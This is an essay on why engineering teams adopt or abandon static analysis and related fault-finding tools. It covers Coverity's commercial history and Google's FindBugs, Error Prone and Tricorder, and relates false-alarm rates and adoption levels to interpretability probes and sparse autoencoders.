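# Why engineering teams adopt or abandon safety analysis tools, and what that implies for interpretability

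## What these tools do, and what counts as adopting one

Software engineers have three main families of tools for finding dangerous faults before a product reaches its users. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash or misbehave. Formal methods specify a system mathematically and then check or prove that the system meets the specification. All three are decades old, and engineers have made some of the tools part of their daily work, never used others, and abandoned many. Interpretability, the examination of an AI model's internal workings and not only its inputs and outputs, is much younger. Its developers now face the same question as the makers of the older tools, whether anyone will regularly use it to find faults.

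### Finding a fault in a program

Large programs often do several things at once. Programmers use locks to stop two parts of a program from changing the same record at the same time. One part takes the lock, and any other part that needs the record waits until the lock is released. Suppose a bank's program locks an account and checks the balance. If there is enough money, it pays out and unlocks the account. If there isn't, it stops with an error message, but the programmer forgot to make it unlock the account first. The program seems to work until a customer asks for too much, and then every other operation on that account waits forever.

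A static analyser can find this before any customer runs the code. It traces each path through the code and reports any path on which a lock has no matching unlock. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) uses this check to explain Coverity, a commercial analyser that grew out of academic research. The rule that every lock needs an unlock is trivial, but programmers have to obey it hundreds of times, and they make mistakes without an automatic check.

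Suppose a fuzzer is testing a program that displays photographs, and each file begins with the picture's width and height. The fuzzer changes a few random bytes in a valid file, gives the result to the program, and repeats this, millions of times if necessary. Eventually one of the files has a width of zero, and the program crashes when it divides by the width. The fuzzer saves that file so an engineer can reproduce the crash. Before any of this can happen, someone has to write a fuzzing harness, a small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. A month of fuzzing without a crash shows only that the inputs tried that month didn't crash the program.

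A proof covers every possible run of a system. For example, engineers might want to prove that two traffic lights at a junction never show green together. Only one light can change at a time, and a light can turn green only while the other is red. Both lights start red, so the property holds at first. If it holds before a change, it also holds afterward, because a light turning red adds no new green and the rule prevents a light from turning green unless the other is red. The property therefore holds however long the lights run. This proof is short enough to write by hand, but for real systems engineers use software that searches every state the system can reach or checks each step of a long proof. Either way, the result covers only what someone wrote down, so this proof doesn't rule out both lights staying red all day.

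### Looking inside a model

An AI model has no code of this kind to read. Its developers write the training procedure, and training sets billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody chose by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. As the model processes a text, it computes more numbers, called activations, and most of the methods relevant here start from those. Testing a model with access to its activations or weights is called white-box analysis.

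A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from the activations. To build one for harmful requests, researchers collect some thousands of requests, sort them into harmful and harmless, run the model on each and record the activations a₁, a₂, … aₙ. They then fit a weight to each number so that the score

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

comes out high for the harmful requests and low for the rest. In use, a score above some threshold sets off an alarm. A probe costs little to run, since the model has computed the activations anyway.

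Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without choosing a property to look for in advance. An SAE is a network trained to reconstruct a set of activations as a sum of features, using only a few of the many available each time. Researchers then look up the texts on which a given feature is active. If nearly all those texts concern poisons, the researchers label it a poison feature, though it may actually respond to chemistry in general. Google DeepMind later treated the two methods differently.

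With both, there may be no independent way to check a report, a problem the older tools mostly don't have. An engineer can read the path with the missing unlock or replay the crash. Someone can also read a conversation that a probe has flagged. But if a feature labeled "deception" becomes active while the model writes an ordinary sentence, there may be no ground truth to compare the report against. A model can carry information without using it, and Barez and colleagues warn that researchers have to consider carefully what they conclude from its mere presence in a network.

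### False alarms, missed faults and soundness

A false positive is a report of a fault that isn't there, and a false negative is a fault the tool missed. Reducing one usually increases the other. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) explains that one way to cut false positives is to suppress every report that is less than certain, but some of the suppressed reports will have been right. False positives and false negatives are both hard to count, because nobody has time to judge every report when the code changes thousands of times a day, and nobody knows how many undiscovered faults a program has. The Facebook team therefore counts the reports that engineers act on and the missed faults that are discovered later. Google's analysis teams count "effective false positives", which are reports, right or wrong, that lead to no positive action by the engineer.

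An analysis is sound for a given kind of fault if it misses no fault of that kind. Smaragdakis (2016) points out that the word means nearly the reverse for tools that run the program, where a sound tool warns only of true faults. Almost no commercial static analyser offers soundness, though it seems the obvious thing to want from a safety tool.

A sound analysis has to cover every behaviour the program could show, so where it cannot determine what a piece of code does, it must allow for anything. JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, has an instruction called eval that runs a piece of text as code. The text may come from a user or another computer, in which case nobody can read it in advance. If the analysis allows for eval changing anything, then nothing after that line is certain, and the analysis produces many warnings, nearly all about events that will never happen.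 It also slows down because it has to keep track of all those events. Practical tools therefore commonly treat eval as if it did nothing unless they can work out its text beforehand. *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), a manifesto by researchers in the field, reports that its authors knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that did not make some deliberate choice of this sort.

Coverity's builders went further. Bessey and colleagues write that they tried only to find as many errors as possible, never to verify that there were none. They ignored constructs that produced too many false reports, and in extreme cases they skipped entire files. This approach was controversial among researchers around 2000 but close to standard in commercial products ten years later. Users seem content with the tradeoff. Christakis and Bird surveyed developers at Microsoft and found them willing to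 accept some missed faults in return for far fewer false alarms, according to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026).

A clean report from such a tool proves little, because it means only that the tool found nothing in the parts it checked. A probe has the same limitation. It depends on the examples its builders collected, so it is not guaranteed to detect a new type of harmful request.

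### The arithmetic of rare faults

How much false alarms matter depends on the base rate, which is how common the fault is among everything the tool checks. Suppose an AI developer runs a detector over 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, which produces 90 real alarms and 99,999 false ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 90 out of 100,089, or about one in 1,100. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work.

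Better detection hardly helps. A detector that caught all 100 harmful conversations would still have a precision of about one in a thousand. The false-positive rate is what counts:

| Harmless conversations flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| 0.0001% | 90 | about 10 | about 90% |

If false alarms fall a hundredfold, the same reviewer can review every alarm in about a week, though eleven in twelve are still false. One way to achieve this is to run a second, more careful check on only the flagged conversations. If it also catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, 81 real alarms remain among roughly 1,000 false ones. That independence is doubtful, because two detectors built from similar examples will tend to wrongly flag the same innocent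 conversations.

Computer security has long had this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office whose computers write a million log entries a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. A detector that caught all 20 would still need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson thought that with so many false alarms, the security officer would quickly learn to ignore every alarm, including the real ones. The paper did not test this, and its intrusion numbers were assumptions, but the arithmetic holds for any detector of rare events.

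Static analysis is easier because ordinary programming faults are not rare. Bessey and colleagues call it close to an empirical law that a reasonable tool always finds some in a large, previously unchecked system. This difference is easy to miss because "false-positive rate" has two meanings. When software engineers quote a false-positive rate of 20%, they normally mean that one report in five is wrong, a precision of 80%. In the table, the rate is the share of all harmless conversations that are wrongly flagged. A probe with a 1% rate may therefore look far better than an analyser with "20% false positives" but be far worse to work with.

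### Four levels of adoption

"Adopted" can mean anything from a trial one afternoon to a legal requirement, so it helps to keep four levels apart.

1. Tried. Somebody has run the tool on real code or a real model, perhaps once, in a pilot or for a research paper.
2. Run routinely. The tool runs every night, or on every change or every new model, without anyone having to decide on it afresh.
3. Acted on. Engineers change something because of what the tool reports. The usual measure is the fix rate, the share of reports that they resolve.
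4. Required for release. The check is a release gate, and the product or model does not ship until it has passed.

These don't always happen in order. A company can require a check that no engineer takes seriously, and a researcher can act on a single trial. Adoption can also reverse. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers on static analysis for security and found a recurring pattern in which a team sets up a tool that then needs more and more attention. In some accounts, the developers use it less and less until it no longer serves its purpose.

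Licence and installation counts are weak evidence of how engineers use a tool. Coverity had about 700 licensed customers at the end of 2009, with over a billion lines of code among them, but those figures don't show how many engineers fixed the problems it found. The person who approves the purchase of a tool is often not the one who has to read its reports.

The clearest numbers on the gap come from computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which companies bought around 1990 to help design and build software. Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, cites a study which found that, a year after their introduction, 70% of such tools and techniques were never used and another 25% were used by only one group. The figures are second-hand, and these were not safety tools. Kemerer's partial explanation could apply to safety tools too. The first project with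 a new tool tends to go worse than the last one without it, and managers who expected an immediate gain give up before any gain arrives.

Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, measured the gap between acquiring a technology and deploying it. They found a very pronounced gap for CASE tools and smaller but still significant gaps for relational databases and a family of high-level programming languages. Their definition, which Swanson reproduces in a review of such research, allows the same kind of measurement between any two stages of adoption. For interpretability, the counterpart of a sales figure would be the number of papers or of downloads of a published SAE, and either count would establish only the first level of adoption.

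### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence about these cases comes from the people who built the tools, at a few large firms. They have the best data, since nobody else can see which reported problems engineers fixed, but they also have an interest in the outcome. Bessey and colleagues were selling their analyser, and they concede the problems of drawing lessons from a single case. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) reports that managers there typically do not require engineers to use static analysis, so the teams behind it collect figures on fixes and satisfaction partly to justify further investment. Such figures can be accurate and still leave out evidence that would weaken the case for the tools.

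Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 people, recruited through their own industry contacts, for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* Sixteen were developers at one large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought the tools were worth using, but 19 had had trouble understanding the results. The interviews are good evidence about what annoys people who already know these tools, but weaker evidence about why whole companies go without them.

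Literature reviews cover more ground than single studies, but not necessarily in more depth. More than two thirds of the papers that Wadhams and colleagues read mention false positives, nearly twice as many as mention the next complaint, poorly presented output. Because this is a count of papers, a passing remark counts as much as a full investigation. False positives may well be the main reason developers abandon these tools, but they are also the most obvious complaint to mention.

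There are few controlled comparisons, in which only one thing changes and the effect is recorded. In the best-known one, Facebook kept the same analyser but changed when engineers saw its reports. However, this was one company's experience before and after the change, without random assignment.

Failures are almost certainly under-reported. A company that bought an analyser and forgot about it has little reason to publish this, and its supplier has even less. The Google paper says that many attempts to bring static analysis into an organisation fail, but it gives no figure. Google described its own failures in some detail, but in a paper about the system that later succeeded. A firm that stopped after its third attempt might never have written such a paper.

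## Coverity: selling a bug finder to companies that had not asked for one

Coverity, the name of both the analyser and the company that sold it, came out of research at Stanford University. According to *Comparison of Open Source and Commercial Static Analysis Solutions* by Samocha (2013), a director at the company, the future founders published a first study in 2000 that reported over 500 faults in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Five of the lead researchers later started the company, according to Government Technology, and it began selling the tool in 2002. *System-specific static bug finding*, a set of slides by Engler, Chou and colleagues, reports more than 100 customers and describes the company as cash-positive from the start. By December 2009 Coverity had about 700 customers.

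The researchers expected their tool to be easy to sell. It could already handle millions of lines of real code, so they thought it needed only "a pretty box", as they put it in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*. They later gave two reasons why this was naive. In the laboratory, a few people had checked a few programs, but customers had thousands of programmers and hundreds of programs, and almost every company did at least one thing strangely. The researchers had also been their own users, whereas the new users often didn't understand the tool, and some had reasons to hope it would find nothing.

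### A trial in a day

The product was a set of checkers, each looking for violations of one rule. Some rules apply to any program. For example, a program should not use a block of memory after giving it back, because another part of the program may have stored something else there. Other rules apply only to one system, such as a requirement to call one function before another. As with the lock check, the analyser looked for paths that broke a rule, and it could follow a path from one function into the next.

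Even simple checkers could find serious faults. In the X Window System, which draws the windows on many Unix computers, a programmer meant to test whether the user was the administrator but left out a pair of brackets. The program therefore compared a function's memory address with zero. That address is never zero, so the test always gave the same answer, and any local user could take full control of the machine. A Coverity engineer had written the checker that found this fault only as an exercise to learn Coverity's system, and the company included it because it had no reason not to.

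To sell the tool, Coverity usually sent a salesperson and an engineer to the customer's office. The engineer set the tool up in the morning and ran it on the customer's code, often millions of lines that nobody at Coverity had seen. The results meeting was that afternoon, which left no time to pick out the best reports, and the engineer had to explain any report that someone asked about. Sending people made each sale more expensive, but staff on site could correct a customer who dismissed a real fault as a false positive.

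After buying the tool, most companies ran it every night with their build, the process that turns source code into a working program. They typically wanted it to finish within 12 hours, which meant checking at least 1,400 lines a minute. The reports went into a database, where developers marked each one as a true error or a false positive.

### Before the first report

The first obstacle was getting at the code. Only the build process reliably shows which files belong to a program, and companies would not let an outsider change it. Coverity first ran the customer's build with make, a standard build command, recorded the instructions it printed, and ran them again with the analyser in place of the compiler. One potential customer didn't use make, and Coverity gave up on the sale. At another company, Coverity's script misread the name of a folder and moved to the top level of the disk. The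 customer's build then ran its usual command for deleting temporary files, which erased everything on the machine.

Coverity's engineers changed the tool so that it started the build itself and recorded every request the build made to the operating system. Users then only had to type one extra word before their build command. Soon afterward, the engineers visited a large company whose build engineer started builds by pressing a button, so there was no command to add the word to.

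Reading the code was harder than finding it. Compilers accept plenty of code that breaks the language's official standard, and programmers assume that whatever their compiler accepts is correct. An analyser that follows the standard rejects such code, and if the offending line is in a file that all the others include, it rejects the whole program. Customers then reasonably asked how a tool that couldn't read their code was going to find faults in it.

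Coverity licensed a parser, the component that reads code, from Edison Design Group, which had worked on parsing since 1989. Coverity's engineers still had to write translation code for each compiler they supported, and by early 2009 they had also added special cases at more than 400 places in the parser. A full-time team did only this work. Some customers used compilers that were decades old, because changing the compiler of a safety-critical system can mean certifying the system again, and Coverity sometimes had to buy copies of these compilers on eBay. Customers almost never handed over their source code, so Coverity's sales engineers typed out from memory the lines that caused problems.

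The person running the tool often had little interest in solving these problems. Many companies judged their build engineers only by whether every tool in the nightly build finished without reporting a failure, so these engineers saw Coverity as one more thing that might fail. They had no reason to change code that the official compiler accepted, and they were often not the ones who would suffer if the program later broke.

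Even when the tool ran and found a serious fault, the developers didn't always care. In many trials it found memory corruption in important code, and someone replied that the program would crash and they would get a call. Bessey and colleagues attribute this to a lack of accountability, since nobody is blamed for a crash that the testers can't reproduce. Others in these meetings said they were only there for security, or that the author of the code had left years ago.

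Some developers insisted that real faults were correct code. One wrongly argued that the language allowed a program to write one place past the end of an array, and similar disputes came up every few months. When Coverity's staff won such an argument, they tended to lose the sale. They therefore tried to get as many people as possible into the results meeting, hoping that a respected colleague would recognize the fault or remember suffering from a similar one. These meetings also led to unexpected sales elsewhere. One networking company agreed to buy the tool and laid off 110 people a week later, and some of them suggested a trial to their new employers, which led to four sales.

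### How many false alarms users would accept

In Coverity's experience, having more than 30% of reports be false easily caused problems. People ignored the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false reports. As developers lost trust in the tool, they labeled complicated but correct reports as false, which lowered trust further. Coverity aimed to keep false reports below 20% for its stable checkers, and when it had to choose, it typically accepted missing some real bugs to avoid false alarms. Even with 30% false reports, 70% are real, a share that a detector of very rare events can seldom match.

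Individual reports mattered as well as the average. If roughly the first three were wrong, people tended to dismiss the whole tool. A single stupid mistake could also do lasting damage, because an expensive tool needs someone inside the company to champion it, and that person's rivals would repeat the story. Black Duck, which now sells Coverity, still promotes accuracy as a way to save developers from sorting through false positives.

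The 30% and 20% figures are rules of thumb from people selling the product, who did not publish a test of them. There is better evidence for their claim that developers misjudge reports they don't understand. *Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities* (Baca, Petersen and colleagues, 2009) reports an industry experiment that used real vulnerabilities and a state-of-the-art analyser. Average developers could not correctly identify the security warnings, and only those with specific experience did better than chance. Experience with static analysis more than doubled the number of correct answers, and experience with both static analysis and security almost tripled it.

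Misjudging a warning can do harm whether the warning is real or false. In a later case study, *Improving software security with static automated code analysis in an industry setting*, Baca, Carlsson and colleagues (2012) found that developers had more difficulty classifying warnings than correcting the code. Sometimes they "corrected" a false positive and created a vulnerability in code that had been safe.

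Coverity's builders first hoped to eliminate false positives with better technology. They gave up this hope once they saw that users also labelled true reports as false positives, which a more accurate analyser could not prevent.

### When better analysis made things worse

For many years Coverity left out checkers for concurrency errors, including data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and at least one of them changes it. These errors were not too difficult to find, but they were hard to explain, because the user has to imagine two sequences of events interleaving in exactly the wrong order. The makers of another analyser, PREfix, avoided reporting races for similar reasons.

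Bessey and colleagues conclude from this that whenever a checker relies on complicated analysis, users have to repeat that analysis mentally to believe the report. They therefore often preferred to look for faults that a simple analysis could find. They used their most sophisticated methods to remove false reports, because users would never have to follow that reasoning. In some respects, the commercial product found less than the research version had.

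Finding more errors could also anger the customer. At one company, version 2.4 of the tool found about 2,400 errors, and over time the developers fixed about half of them. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade seemed to have undone all the team's work, and wanted to know why Coverity had missed the new errors the first time if they were real. The code was probably better than before, but the manager needed a graph showing fewer errors to earn a bonus.

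To avoid this, some customers never upgraded, and others upgraded and then went back to the old version. Companies that used the tool as a release gate were the most likely to refuse an upgrade just before a release, when a better check would have been most useful. A strict gate can therefore give a company a reason to keep its checks weak.

Upgrades that dropped old bug reports also caused trouble, even when they added many more new ones. Users wanted the same results from every run, as from a compiler, even after both the code and the tool had changed. Coverity therefore tried to keep the change in results below 5% per release. This ruled out many improvements whose effects its engineers couldn't predict, and any method that used randomness.

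Many customers also chose not to fix everything. As a rough rule, companies with fewer than 1,000 reports fixed them, while those with more recorded the existing reports and dealt only with new ones. Leaving the old reports alone can be sensible, because much of the code in a large program has not changed for years and any repair might break something that works.

### What users did with the reports

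Linux developers' behavior gives some support to the sellers' view of false alarms. *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* (Guo and Engler, 2009) covers 2,125 Coverity reports on the kernel from 2006 and 2007, of which developers had examined 61%. For the two checkers with the most false positives, developers examined 72% of the reports from the first scan but only 37% and 41% of those from later scans. The rate for all checkers together fell only from 63% to 59%. This fits a loss of trust, but the study did not vary the false-positive rate to test this, and Engler was a founder of Coverity.

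The 20 people Johnson and colleagues interviewed had broader complaints. Nearly all had trouble understanding results, 17 had problems customizing their tools, and 15 said the tools fitted badly into their work. Fourteen complained about the output, a category that included false positives, and some of them thought that false alarms and long lists would be less of a burden if the tools presented them better. Four had used Coverity, and two of them said its biggest drawback was that it ran outside their editor, so they had to keep clicking back and forth.

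The sellers' account and the interviews overlap more than they seem to. If a developer misunderstands a true report and marks it false, Coverity's database records a false positive, but the developer would describe the same event to an interviewer as a confusing message.

Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) present a more direct challenge in *False negative*, based on interviews with 20 practitioners about static analysis for security. Nearly all preferred extra false alarms to missed vulnerabilities. Most would accept far more than 20% false reports, and some would accept 80% or more. An engineer who worked on car sensors explained that one missed fault could cost millions.

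People may tolerate more or fewer false reports than they say they would. One interviewee had told an employer that a tool whose reports were 80% false was a waste of time. Another, who claimed to be willing to read 100 false reports to get some genuine ones, worked on a project that had rejected such tools because they found nothing genuine. The acceptable rate probably depends on how bad the real faults are, so Coverity's 30% won't necessarily hold everywhere.

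The best evidence of what developers did about alerts comes from outside the company. In *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* (2019), Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams followed 39,495 Coverity alerts in five open-source projects that had each used the tool for at least five years. They counted an alert as fixed if it disappeared after a developer changed the file, unless the developer had deleted the file or suppressed the alert.

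| Project | Alerts | Fixed | Median days until fixed | Marked false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 17,133 | 36.7% | 245 | 4.3% |
| Firefox | 12,945 | 48.4% | 124 | 7.4% |
| Samba | 4,186 | 27.4% | 39.5 | 2.5% |
| Kodi | 2,325 | 49.5% | 36 | 3.6% |
| oVirt-engine | 2,906 | 31.3% | 96 | 44.0% |

The method is approximate, since a developer may change a file for some other reason or fix a fault by editing a different file. The low figures in the last column also make the tool look better than it was, because developers often recorded no verdict. In Linux they had entered anything for only 15% of alerts. Among the alerts that developers marked as a bug, as intentional or as false, about a third were false in Linux, Firefox and Samba. That share is probably too high, because developers often fix a fault without labeling it.

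oVirt-engine, which manages virtual computers, is the awkward case for a 30% limit. Its developers marked 44% of all alerts false, yet they kept running Coverity almost daily for nearly six years and fixed almost a third of what it reported. Two types of alert made up 41% of the total, and developers fixed only 10.9% of one and 1.6% of the other. They may have learned which reports to skip. Still, Imtiaz and colleagues deliberately chose projects that had kept the tool, so their figures cannot show how many others had dropped it.

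Some of the early technical problems also persisted. In August 2016 a faulty Coverity update added 3,085 alerts to Firefox's list. That November a scan of Linux produced 18,016 parse errors, all of which disappeared in the next scan that same day. Imtiaz and colleagues excluded both batches from their totals.

Developers did eventually fix the alerts in the table, so false alarms can't directly explain the long waits. The size of the repairs can't explain them either, because a fix typically changed about four lines in the affected file. In four of the five projects, the severity Coverity assigned to an alert had no detectable relation to how long it waited. Developers were slow to fix even true, easily repaired faults, so a lower false-positive rate alone would not have been enough to prevent the delays.

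Part of the reason may be that someone has to make time to read the reports. In a 2009 discussion of a Linux security hole, *Fun with NULL pointers, part 2*, the commenter msmeissn wrote that Coverity had announced finding the fault, but that reading and investigating all its reports was a lot of work and not much fun. Another participant said the bug had gone unfixed for months after Coverity reported it.

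Delay also makes reports harder to judge. When Linux developers took more than a year to examine a report, they marked it "unsure" 54% of the time, compared with 17% for reports they examined sooner. One developer told Guo and Engler that many maintainers use their inbox as a to-do list, and that a report they don't act on quickly is likely to be forgotten. Guo and Engler suggested running the analysis while programmers are still writing the code, and Facebook later had far more success with reports delivered during code review than with reports from overnight runs.

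## Google: three failed attempts with one tool, then a success

In 2006, a small Google team called BugBot also began by running FindBugs, a free static analyser for Java programs, over the company's code every night. FindBugs looks for code patterns that usually mean a mistake. By 2007 it checked for nearly 300 such patterns, and an engineer could check most of its warnings by reading a few lines of code. William Pugh of the University of Maryland, one of its two creators, worked with the team. Even so, three attempts to make FindBugs part of engineers' daily work failed.

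### A dashboard, a triage team and comments in code review

BugBot first put the results on a dashboard, where engineers could look up the warnings for their own projects. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers used the dashboard. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the dashboard was outside engineers' usual work, and separating new warnings from old ones distracted them.

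The team then read the warnings itself and filed bug reports for the most important ones. *Using FindBugs On Production Software* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2007) describes a period in which two engineers read all the warnings, and developers fixed more than two thirds of the issues those engineers reported. Two people could not keep doing this for a whole company. In May 2009, Google tried a "Fixit" week, in which hundreds of engineers got through 3,954 of the 9,473 FindBugs warnings.

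| | Two engineers, by 2007 | Fixit week, May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings reviewed | 1,307 | 3,954 |
| Bug reports filed | 938 (72%) | 1,746 (44%) |
| Fixed | 651 (50%) | 640 (16%) |

The comparison is rough because the earlier work may already have removed the worst faults. But even with plenty of people and the company's attention, engineers at the Fixit fixed only about one in six of the warnings they read.

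The BugBot team also tried adding FindBugs to code review. At Google, a colleague has to read and approve every change before it enters the shared codebase. FindBugs ran whenever an engineer sent a change for review, and its warnings appeared as comments beside the code. Engineers could hide false positives and set a minimum confidence level for the warnings they saw. This attempt overlapped with the others, since Ayewah and colleagues had just finished a first version in 2007.

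Google dropped these comments in 2011, when it replaced its code-review software. Engineers had lost confidence in the tool because too many of its warnings weren't worth acting on. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) adds that the system couldn't keep up with the codebase, so some results arrived late or out of date.

Personal settings also caused problems, because when one engineer removed a certain kind of fault from a project, a colleague who had hidden that warning would soon reintroduce it. Sadowski and colleagues saw engineers give up on a tool after discovering this. In 2014 only 35 developers at Google ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once. Google had also tried the commercial analysers Coverity and Klocwork, but both had largely fallen out of use.

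### Why engineers left real bugs alone

False alarms can't fully explain the Fixit's results, because it confirmed that many of the warnings were real bugs. A significant fraction weren't important enough to fix. Google attributes this to the survivor effect. FindBugs was checking code that engineers had already tested and reviewed, and much of it was in use. Someone would have noticed and fixed a fault that crashed a program every day, so most of the remaining faults did little harm. Finding the serious faults that way took more work than reading a warning would have, but the work was done by the time the warnings came.

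Ayewah and colleagues give an example from Sun's Java software. A piece of code prints a dot in place of any character it can't display, so it tests whether the character's number is below 32 or above 128. Java stores a byte as a number from −128 to 127, so the test for "above 128" can never succeed, and FindBugs correctly reports this. The program still works because the numbers that should have been above 128 come out negative, and are therefore below 32. Fixing the test would make the code clearer but take an engineer's time, and might introduce a worse bug.

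Google later asked developers about errors found at different stages. Developers who encountered errors while building new code considered 74% of them real problems and 6% critical. Those who received corrections for the same problems in existing code considered 21% real and none critical. These are opinions, and people may take an error more seriously when it stops their work. Still, the gap is large and fits the Fixit's results.

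The survivor effect is probably weaker for security holes. Testing and everyday use expose faults that ordinary inputs trigger, but attackers look for inputs nobody has tried, so a serious hole can survive for years. Google notes in a later book chapter on its static analysis that reviewers might accept a much higher false-positive rate from analyses that find critical security problems.

### Errors that stop the build

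While BugBot was struggling, the engineers who maintained Google's C++ compiler found a way to make reports hard to ignore. They would add a check to the compiler, run it over the entire codebase, and use software to fix every existing instance of the fault. They turned the check on only after that, as an error that stopped the build. They avoided warnings because they had found that developers ignored them.

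Google built Error Prone to do the same for Java. Its first check looked for misuse of a function that stops a program if a value is missing. The function takes the value first and an error message second, but programmers sometimes swapped them. The function then tested the message, which was never missing, so the test always passed.

The Error Prone team ran this check over all of Google's Java code and generated a correction for each mistake. Another internal tool split the corrections into small changes, tested them, and sent each to the team that owned the code. Once the owners had approved them all, the Error Prone team switched on the error. If it had done so earlier, builds would have failed across the company because of old code that seemed to work. Instead, the people who wanted the check did most of the cleanup, and developers saw the error only if they had just made the mistake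 themselves.

Developers didn't seem to mind the corrections. In a survey of those who received one, 57% were happy to have it, 41% were neutral and 2% responded negatively. By January 2018, 162 people had contributed 733 checks to Error Prone. One of the checks found 31 places where part of a calculation always came to zero, all in code that had passed review.

### Tricorder and its admission rules

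Many serious faults don't suit a compiler error, because no program can repair them automatically or because the check is sometimes wrong. For these Google built Tricorder, a platform that runs many different analysers on each change and posts their results in code review. The rules for the two places differ:

| | Compiler error | Code-review comment |
|---|---|---|
| Effective false positives | None | Under 10% |
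| Subject | Correctness only | Also style and readability |
| Existing instances | Tool's makers fix them first | Mostly left alone |
| Speed | Adds under 5% to build time | Results within 5 to 10 minutes |
| Can the author ignore it? | No | Yes, but the reviewer will see |

In both places, the report must be easy to understand and show what to do about the problem. Tricorder's analysers must also find problems that could make a real difference to the code. The 10% limit is a judgment, not a research result, and one of the people behind it admits picking the number somewhat arbitrarily.

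Tricorder succeeded in code review, where FindBugs had failed, so the timing of the reports can't by itself explain its success. Tricorder normally showed results only on the lines an engineer had changed, and everyone on a project saw the same results. Google made these changes together and never tested them separately, so it is hard to know how much each one mattered.

Removing personal settings had an unplanned benefit. Users immediately complained about annoying results, and when the engineers asked why, they found faults in the analysers. For example, a C++ style checker was also running on files in Objective-C, a different language, where its results were useless. Objective-C programmers had been hiding these results, so nobody who could fix the checker had heard about the problem.

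Every Tricorder comment has a "Not useful" button, which lets the engineer file a bug against the analyser. Reviewers can also click "Please fix" to ask the author for a change, and authors can apply a suggested fix with a click. Sadowski and colleagues calculate a rate for each analyser:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

An analyser whose rate reaches 10% goes on probation, and its author has to show progress. The Tricorder team may switch it off immediately if the rate exceeds 25%, and may also remove an analyser that uses too much computing power or whose author doesn't fix reported bugs. The team has rarely had to remove one permanently, but the threat of removal seems to work. One analyser, which checked the documentation in Java code, came off probation, but then a new bug sharply raised its rate. Its author used the clicks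 and bug reports to find the cause and released a fix about nine weeks later.

In January 2018, Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, authors applied about 3,000 automatic fixes, and "Not useful" got 250 clicks. About three years earlier, Tricorder had averaged 31,000 changes and 716 "Please fix" clicks a day, so those clicks had grown much faster than changes. People outside the Tricorder team had written 125 of its 146 analysers.

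### When a correct warning counts as a false alarm

A report is an effective false positive if the developer doesn't act on it, whether or not the report is correct. An analyser might wrongly flag a line as searching a table for a value when the programmer meant to search for a key. If the programmer rewrites the line to make its purpose clearer, the report isn't an effective false positive. A report of a real fault is one if the programmer doesn't understand the message and moves on.

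Error Prone had a case of this in 2014. Programmers often build messages from a template such as "%d errors in %s", supplying a value for each placeholder. In many functions %d stands for a whole number and %s for text, but one function in Guava, Google's Java library, recognised only %s. Given that template and two values, it would fill only the %s and have a value left over, so Error Prone warned that there were too many values.

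About once a week, someone counted two placeholders and two values and reported the warning as wrong, but it was right every time. The team kept the analysis the same and changed the message to say that the function accepts only %s, and the complaints stopped. Misread wording also caused 75% of the bugs that Tricorder users filed against another analyser.

Google can't directly measure what the definition describes, because clicks don't show how many people read a comment and ignored it, or fixed the problem in their own editor before a reviewer could click anything. In the 2015 figures, Tricorder produced about 93,000 results a day and received fewer than 800 "Please fix" and "Not useful" clicks. Most of those results were on unchanged lines and never appeared in the review, but Sadowski and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the rest anyone had seen.

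The code provides better evidence. After Tricorder began flagging a redundant operation in C++, the number of instances in the codebase fell as developers stopped adding new ones and cleaned up old ones. For similar checks, the number fell or stopped growing.

### What Google gave up

Google kept false alarms low partly by keeping its analyses simple. Almost all of them examine one function at a time, so they can miss bugs that involve more than one. Suppose one function looks up a customer and returns nothing if the customer doesn't exist, and another function crashes because it uses the result without checking it. To find this bug, an analyser has to follow the missing value from one function into the other, as Coverity's did and Facebook's does.

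The size of Google's codebase makes deeper analysis harder there than elsewhere. Its two billion lines of code are in a single repository, and any part could end up in any program, so checking one small change might in principle mean analysing everything. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* calls deeper analysis technically feasible but, as of January 2018, not a priority. It would have needed a prohibitive investment in infrastructure and then more work to reduce false positives, and there were still plenty of simple checks to write.

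This is a sensible order of work, but it leaves the value of deeper analysis unknown. The Google engineers acknowledge that even estimating its costs and benefits would be expensive. Their figures are good evidence that simple checks were worth having, but we can learn very little from them about what those checks missed.

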